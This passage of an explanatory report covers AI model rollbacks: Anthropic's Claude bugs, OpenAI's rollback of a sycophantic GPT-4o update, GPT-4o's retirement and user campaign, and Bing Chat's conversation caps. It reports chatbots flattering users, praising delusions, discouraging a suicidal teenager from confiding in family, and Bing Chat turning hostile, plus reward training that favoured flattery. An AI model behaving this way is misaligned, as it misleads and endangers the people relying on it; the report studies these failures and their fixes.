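The version from before 26 August therefore also contained the deeper bug. Rolling back presumably helped because it restored the workaround. Anthropic fixed the bug permanently by replacing the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. It also rolled back Sonnet 4, even though its engineers could not reproduce the fault there, much as Hilton would advise.

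The first correction was incomplete. On 9 September, Anthropic listed the routing fault and the Haiku 3.5 fault as resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). On 12 September, it added that the Haiku 3.5 fault had also affected Opus 3.

### Why it took weeks to find them

Thirty days passed between the first misrouted requests and the fix. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules protected users by limiting engineers' access to unreported conversations, but this also kept the engineers from examples they needed. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

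The early routing fault resembles Google's canary example, in which a bad version fails often but receives so little traffic that the overall failure rate hardly changes. Comparing answer quality between groups of servers might have exposed the fault sooner, if Anthropic had had an evaluation that could tell good answers from slightly worse ones. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

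Some outside engineers thought Anthropic was more at fault than its explanation suggested. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. Hearn has a point, since the approximate method had a definite right answer to test against. But a simple test might still have passed, because the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Doing so gives Anthropic access to more chips, and its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, said the company had been short of capacity for much of that July and August.

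Accounts this detailed are rare. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it does not typically share this much about its infrastructure. Other developers may have had similar faults without publishing them.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic published a comparable account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026 after about a month of complaints about Claude Code. It again attributes the problems to three separate changes, this time in the product built around the model. Customers who called the model directly through the API were unaffected.

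On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company restored it to high on 7 April, after 34 days. Restoring a default is about as easy as a rollback can be. Most of the delay came from deciding whether the complaints outweighed the gain in speed.

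The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. When the company later gave two of its models the faulty code and the related code they needed, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may therefore make some faults quicker to diagnose, even as they make products more complicated.

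The third change was a line in the system prompt that told Claude to keep its messages short. Anthropic released it on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader evaluations then showed a 3 per cent drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

The shorter reasoning and the shorter messages were not bugs in the usual sense, since the software did what its designers intended. Google's engineers have begun to study outages of this sort, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to preventing failures in which no single component breaks. An alarm for crashes and delays would not have triggered a rollback in either case, and the shorter reasoning would have reduced the measured delay.

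Anthropic has promised broader evaluations, gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. In both years, users' reports were essential to finding the faults. None of the six corrections required Anthropic to restore older weights, so they show how quickly a developer can reverse changes to the layers around a model, which is probably easier than reversing a change to the model itself.

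The corrections also did not fix work that customers had already done. Programmers who accepted poor code from Claude Code in March still had it in their products after Anthropic repaired the tool in April. On 23 April the company reset usage limits for all subscribers, which let them use Claude more, but programmers still had to find and rewrite the poor code themselves.

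## The April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update

Anthropic repaired the software around its models, but in April 2025 OpenAI had to restore an older version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

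### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to the company's second and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced better "intelligence and personality" but admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people too much).

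Users soon posted examples. ChatGPT had told one of them to invest $30,000 in selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, according to VentureBeat (2025). ChatGPT had also praised the clarity of a user pretending to have paranoid delusions.

After monitoring usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. Willison (2025) published both versions, which show that OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap. Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, said that system prompts were too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. The flattery came from training, so OpenAI had to replace the model's weights.

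OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the earlier version back overnight, and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, the company takes a base model, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

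The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on these ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

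Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not give the weights of its signals, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the total and the main signal for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. Raising approval's share to 25 per cent leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.70 to 0.675. A second change of the same size would also look harmless if engineers tested it alone, but the two together raise the share to 30 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

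### Why every review stage passed the update

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a release. The first, offline evaluations, covered areas such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Their investigation for *The New York Times*, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

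The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, whereas a sycophantic chatbot harms people who use it in good faith. OpenAI did test how the model answered questions about suicide and health. It also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress rather than to block releases.

Staff who tried the update by hand came closest to stopping it. According to OpenAI, some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources describe a clearer warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified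 the sycophancy before the release, and the company took considerably longer than two days to act on it.

The last check was an A/B test, which works like a canary release but compares users' reactions instead of error rates. OpenAI tested several candidates this way. Users preferred answers from the candidate known internally as HH, and those who used it were more likely to come back each day. Managers gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and released HH, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the decision with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concludes that OpenAI released the update too early.

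### A trial cannot catch a fault that users like

A larger A/B test, which engineers normally use to find rarer faults, would not have helped here, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people preferred HH. A longer test might not have helped either. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but HH also did well on how often people returned each day, which is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up.

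In a later experiment, users' ratings tracked accuracy poorly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three had standing instructions, one to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter the user mildly and one to flatter the user strongly, while a baseline had no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9 per cent, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly flattering version 8.7 per cent. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and the strongly flattering version about the same as the baseline.

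A company that relied on those ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and would have had no reason to reject the least accurate one. However, extra flattery did not raise ratings above the baseline, so people may penalize disagreement more than they reward praise. HH might also have won its A/B test partly for other reasons, such as better answers in science and coding.

The public complained within a day about a version that the trial group had liked. The most likely explanation is that an A/B test averages everyone's reactions, so a minority's strong dislike of a change can go unnoticed. After release, that minority can post screenshots, and some people deliberately gave ChatGPT absurd ideas to see whether it would praise the ideas. But Jang said that some users had enjoyed the update's outgoing, emoji-filled style, especially for brainstorming.

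Catching this kind of fault requires a test that does not depend on whether the user is pleased. One of Naveed and Fain's tests checks whether a model judges the same work differently when the user claims to have written it. A developer can run that test before releasing the model.

### Why the rollback took only a day

OpenAI had favourable conditions for a rollback. The previous version had served all of ChatGPT's users until a few days earlier, so OpenAI still had it and knew it could handle the traffic. Users who complained about the update wanted the previous version back. Customers had also had little time to build anything that relied on the new version's behaviour. Developers who used the model name chatgpt-4o-latest always received ChatGPT's newest version, but OpenAI offered its GPT-4.1 models to those who wanted something more stable.

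ChatGPT had hundreds of times as many users as Lee Luda, but its large audience did not make the reversal hard either. The episode did some damage to OpenAI's reputation, and the rollback removed any improvements the update contained. Users bore any harm from advice they had already taken. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on answers designed only to make them feel good.

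### The restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. An older version might have been safer, but these gains were enough to rule it out after GG had been in service for about a month.

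OpenAI also had no sycophancy test ready for releases, so it probably could not tell how much safer an older version would have been. CNN (2025) asked the restored chatbot whether the reporter was a god. The chatbot replied that there was no literal evidence for this, but offered to explore the idea metaphorically. That was better than agreeing, but a single question cannot show that a fault has gone. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised the same doubt that May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*. He also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one.

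Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to it about suicide that month and died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in family. Any part the chatbot played in his death would have involved GG or an earlier version.

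Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their case puts chatbot sycophancy before a jury, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026). Other plaintiffs followed, including a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged manic thinking (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

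Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases and the lawsuits don't prove that GG was the cause, since people used several versions and some were already unwell. But they are a reason for developers to test a version they plan to restore as carefully as a new one. The developer in O'Brien and colleagues' hijacking scenario did this before restoring anything, whereas OpenAI restored GG while still developing its tests.

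### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, and problems with personality or reliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had expected the April update to have small effects, so it had not announced it in advance.

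The first published scores came in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users. GPT-4o was evidently still much more sycophantic than it needed to be more than three months after the rollback.

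OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because GPT-5 could have learned to score well with the grader just as HH had learned to please users. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement but warns that this sort of training may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Some outside evidence suggests the change was real. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

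OpenAI then extended its tests. In May it said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. By October its baseline safety tests included emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026, OpenAI piloted a check that took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last answer. Software labelled the results. This lets the company see how a model handles realistic requests without exposing anyone to it. But the check could miss a new model that gives in gradually, because the older model wrote the earlier answers.

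Other researchers have found this kind of gradual failure in current models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models in 500 scenarios, each with five messages and five replies. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, or became cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. Measurements of sycophancy are also unreliable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes a model's sycophancy score. It also reports a concern that researchers usually rely on automated judges without checking that people would agree with them.

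Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but the rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). A release check based only on the overall rate could pass a model that often flatters people on the subjects where they are most vulnerable.

The promise to block a popular but sycophantic release is harder to check from outside, and the commercial pressure remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo linked to his announcement set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. HH had done well on a related measure, whether users came back daily.

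## The retirement, return and final removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI undid the April update in a day, but it took two attempts, six months apart, to retire GPT-4o. By the first attempt, in August 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that this was the longest run of any default, excluding the original ChatGPT model.

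### Removal without notice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. During the launch demonstration, staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and complaints soon filled its Reddit forum. Some people had lost a way of working and suspected that ChatGPT now sent their questions to cheaper models. Others had lost something closer to a companion. One user wrote, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

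### Return for paying users

OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman said that paying users could keep GPT-4o and that the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours of the launch, while Platformer dates Altman's announcement to Sunday 10 August. Altman also admitted that suddenly ending models people depended on for work had been a mistake.

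Bringing the model back was probably easy, because OpenAI had never stopped serving GPT-4o to developers through its API. But free users, who made up most of ChatGPT's audience, never regained access after the removal on 7 August.

Subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it, because in September OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation.

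OpenAI gave mixed signals about how long GPT-4o would remain available. According to the #keep4o movement's own *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), Altman promised "plenty of notice" in August and said in October that there were no plans to retire the model. In November OpenAI told developers that API access to chatgpt-4o-latest, the version matching the one in ChatGPT, would end in mid-February. KMJournal reported that the company had set no date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT itself.

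### Final removal, 13 February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. ChatGPT subscribers got 15 days' notice, while developers had received about three months' notice of the API change.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now offered what people had liked about it and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not mention safety or the lawsuits against it, so by its own account this was a retirement and not a withdrawal.

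Until 3 April, business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Everyone else's old conversations continued with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

People with some technical skill could still use GPT-4o through the API, and a few tried to build their own versions that way. But OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February. It had said in March 2025 that it planned to turn the improved model into a dated snapshot, but Wu still found no such snapshot in August 2026. The newest one available dated from November 2024, so anyone attached to the way GPT-4o talked in 2025 could go back only to an older model with the same name.

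### The campaign after the removal

On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. A petition to keep GPT-4o, which had opened in April 2025, reached 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign. The article describes how the campaigners asked for less over time, first for the model's return, then for OpenAI to publish its weights, and finally for a promise that OpenAI would not delete it.

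In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It pointed out that OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. But those ratings do not measure the harm alleged in the lawsuits, which is the model's effect on people who confide in it. Publishing the weights would also leave OpenAI unable to restrict the model if that allegation proved true.

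OpenAI had not answered these demands by October. It scheduled the oldest API snapshot, from May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The rest of GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### How many people 0.1 per cent was

OpenAI did not say which user base its 0.1 per cent figure referred to. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumed about 100 million daily users, which gives 100,000 people. The #keep4o movement assumed a base of some 800 million and called the percentage "statistical gaslighting". But that assumption would mean that 800,000 people lost GPT-4o, eight times Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate.

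Their better objection is that most people in either total could not have chosen GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had the model selection menu. GPT-4o's share among users who could choose it is therefore 0.1 per cent divided by the fraction of users who had that choice. If one user in twenty paid, for example, the share would be 2 per cent, twenty times the published figure but still a small minority.

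The number would also have been higher if GPT-4o had been easier to reach. Subscribers had to select it manually, and some of their messages went to another model anyway. A daily figure understates how many people used the model at all, since someone who used it two days a week was not counted on the other five.

The figure may have been good enough for OpenAI's purposes, since it shows that few people were still using the old model. But it does not measure how much those people would lose, and someone who has deliberately gone back to an old model every day for six months is likely to lose more than most.

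### What users said they had lost

The best-known study of the protest is *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the social network X, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them using ten categories.

About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by calling it a friend or a source of comfort. About 13 per cent described practical reliance, such as a creative business that used the model as a partner. Some 6 per cent did both, and roughly two-thirds did neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a small group of vocal people in one week and do not measure how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

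Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people angrier, using software to search the posts for words about lost choice and for protest about either rights or grief and betrayal. Among posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. The rate was 51.6 per cent in posts with strong words such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief or betrayal showed no clear link with lost choice.

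Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. This is plausible, and suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by keeping GPT-4o available for a while. But the 51.6 per cent figure is based on only 31 posts, and people who write that a company forced something on them are already close to complaining about their rights. Lai warns that the numbers show associations, not causes, but the #keep4o movement ignored the warning and cited the study as proof that the revolt was "mathematically predictable".

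Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and which could have two, 37 per cent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. Another category, personal support with tasks or a shared history of working together, accounted for 11 per cent. These figures are provisional because Wu had checked the model's choice of reasons against one human reader's on only 200 posts.

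Few people in either study discussed moving to an alternative. In Wu's data, alternatives were the main subject of 2.3 per cent of posts. Lai suggests that many users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote that without the model "he's not Rui". Even a more capable chatbot from a rival would not replace the companion for such a user.

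People react differently to losing a chatbot. When the companion app Soulmate closed, users spoke of deletion, departure or death, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai describes. Some who thought their companion could be moved tried to recreate it on another service. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a similar app, which found that relationships with chatbots generally develop gradually. If GPT-4o's users were similar, its long run as the default model gave many of them time to become attached.

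The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments from August 2025, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a friend. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most healthy people would probably cope, but that some users might grieve as if for a friend because they were losing a support system.

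### Whether the newer models were colder

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 generation. Software scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

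| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was small enough to be chance. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The Keemans considered this result the most critical for safety. But the newer model scored lower for avoiding unsafe advice in a conversation about panic attacks, with 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68.

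These results do not prove that users imagined the change. The scoring software is the Keemans' own commercial product, and they had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three models also scored so close to the maximum for empathy that the test may have been too easy to show differences between them. People may have missed GPT-4o's humour or rhythm, which the software did not measure. The Keemans suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that people remember its best moments.

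### A working support or a dangerous product

The strongest argument for keeping GPT-4o came from disabled users. The #keep4o movement describes the model as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people, and 量子位 cites a *Forbes* report that some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and express themselves. Someone who has built a daily routine around one model's manner has to rebuild that routine when the model is replaced, even if the replacement is better.

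The campaign surveyed 604 users to support this argument. Three-quarters said that GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47 per cent said their therapist viewed this positively, and 79 per cent said that OpenAI's automatic switching had made it harder or impossible to use. The campaign also reports that GPT-5.2 did not meet the accessibility needs of any of these users. A result this extreme suggests that the survey mostly reached committed supporters, who were the least likely to approve of a replacement. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people lost a support they valued, but poor evidence of how many.

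Critics point to the people GPT-4o may have harmed. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and on 6 November two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese record of the case. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

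More suits against OpenAI followed in 2026. In October Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the November cases, announced three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A suit by a man with bipolar disorder is reportedly the first to focus on harm to disabled people (So (2026), in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*). Disability therefore features on both sides of the dispute, perhaps because the model's warmth can help one person organise their thoughts but encourage another's mania.

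OpenAI has been more willing to criticise GPT-4o when promoting its successor. It said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, as Wu notes. In the company's own tests, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. OpenAI still kept offering GPT-4o to the subscribers who most wanted it, with the automatic switching as a partial safeguard.

### The argument that a loved model gains defenders

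In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* names the critic as Terre, apparently the same person, who apologised for the wording but stood by the argument. Terre argued that training on people's ratings had made GPT-4o inclined to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, and that users fought to save the model because they mistook this behaviour for care. On this view, the campaign was a symptom of the fault, and a model can gain defenders even if it is unsafe and has no plan to win them.

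This is partly convincing, because users judge a model by their own conversations and cannot see how it answered a stranger in crisis. If the Keemans' results are right, GPT-4o could seem consistently kind and still miss a teenager's distress, so its popularity is weak evidence of its safety.

But people also get attached to models that nobody accuses of manipulation. On 2 August 2025, days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Platformer reported. Some of GPT-4o's defenders gave practical reasons, or objected to how OpenAI had treated them. If a company treats every objection as evidence that the model has manipulated someone, no objection from its users can persuade it to reconsider.

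The second removal is the best test of how much power such defenders have. In Wu's data, posts peaked around February 2026, at a higher level than in August 2025. Campaigners also announced a mass cancellation of subscriptions for 13 February. OpenAI removed the model anyway, and GPT-4o had still not returned to ChatGPT in October. The defenders delayed its complete removal from ordinary use by 190 days but could not prevent it.

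A 190-day delay would still matter a great deal if a model were dangerous. But OpenAI never declared an emergency, and it might have resisted the first protest if it had. Platformer's columnist wanted labs to give several months' notice before removing a model, except when there was a risk of catastrophic harm.

### Why the second removal held

The most obvious difference between the two attempts to remove GPT-4o is that OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice of the second, though this is probably not the most important difference. The notice gave people time to save conversations, say goodbye and organise. Many thought such short notice broke Altman's promise; Anthropic had given users of the Claude 3 models about two months.

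OpenAI said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings would have been more useful to people who liked GPT-4o's tone than to people who thought of it as a particular companion.

The August and February removals probably differed most in the number of people they affected. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o for almost everyone at once. By February, free users had been without it for six months, and most subscribers had settled on the new default. The lawsuits had meanwhile given OpenAI another reason to retire the model, although the company did not cite them.

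OpenAI ended up removing GPT-4o in stages. Free users lost it in August 2025, subscribers in February 2026 and business Custom GPTs in April, and its removal from the API is scheduled for January 2027. Each stage after the first affected a smaller or better-prepared group. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, the process will have taken 17 months, which is acceptable for an outdated model but far too long for one removed because it is dangerous.

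## Safety restrictions loosened after users objected: Bing Chat, Replika and ChatGPT

Users have had more success against restrictions on models that stay in service than against the removal of GPT-4o, which protesters delayed but could not stop. Microsoft capped the length of conversations with Bing Chat in February 2023 and began raising the caps within five days. The companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay the same month and restored it for existing users about seven weeks later. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to relax its restrictions on ChatGPT but later shelved the most controversial part of the plan.

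### Bing Chat, February to June 2023

In early February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft set no limit on conversation length, and people soon began sharing hostile replies. Fortune (2023) described one that told a user to admit being wrong, apologise and come back with a better attitude. In another conversation the chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and insisted that the reporter's marriage was loveless, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents.

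In *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the preview's first week, Microsoft linked the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions. It suggested this was because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone.

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited all users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. In the announcement, a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1 per cent figure did not show how many conversations exceeded the new cap but had fewer than 50 messages.

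The caps met a backlash on social media, Windows Central reported in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Five days after announcing them, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users had asked for longer chats. It raised the caps slightly and promised to raise them further. It also said that only "a handful of cases" had prompted the limits, and that internal testing would not typically have found those cases.

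| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft raised Bing Chat's per-session and daily caps sixfold in 104 days. The later dates come from Digital Trends, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

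The first cap, 5 questions, was almost certainly too tight. Microsoft had seen trouble from about 15 questions onwards, so it could more than double the cap without reaching that length. Allowing 20 or 30 turns needed a better reason, which Microsoft had, at least in part. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the company had added a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had written what, which dealt with the first of the two causes. Microsoft also tried the 20-turn cap over a weekend "to see how things go", and could have returned to 15.

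Microsoft's fix for the second cause, the chatbot's tendency to match a user's tone, is less clear. Microsoft planned to let users choose a more precise or more creative tone, but this would not necessarily stop the chatbot from responding angrily to an angry user. In *The new Bing* (2023), its April account of Bing's safeguards, Microsoft still gave the turn limit as its remedy for what it called "conversational drift" and was still evaluating others. In its posts about the caps, Microsoft did not report how often the chatbot gave bad replies before or after any of the changes, so outsiders could not use the posts to verify its claim that quality had improved.

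### Replika, February and March 2023

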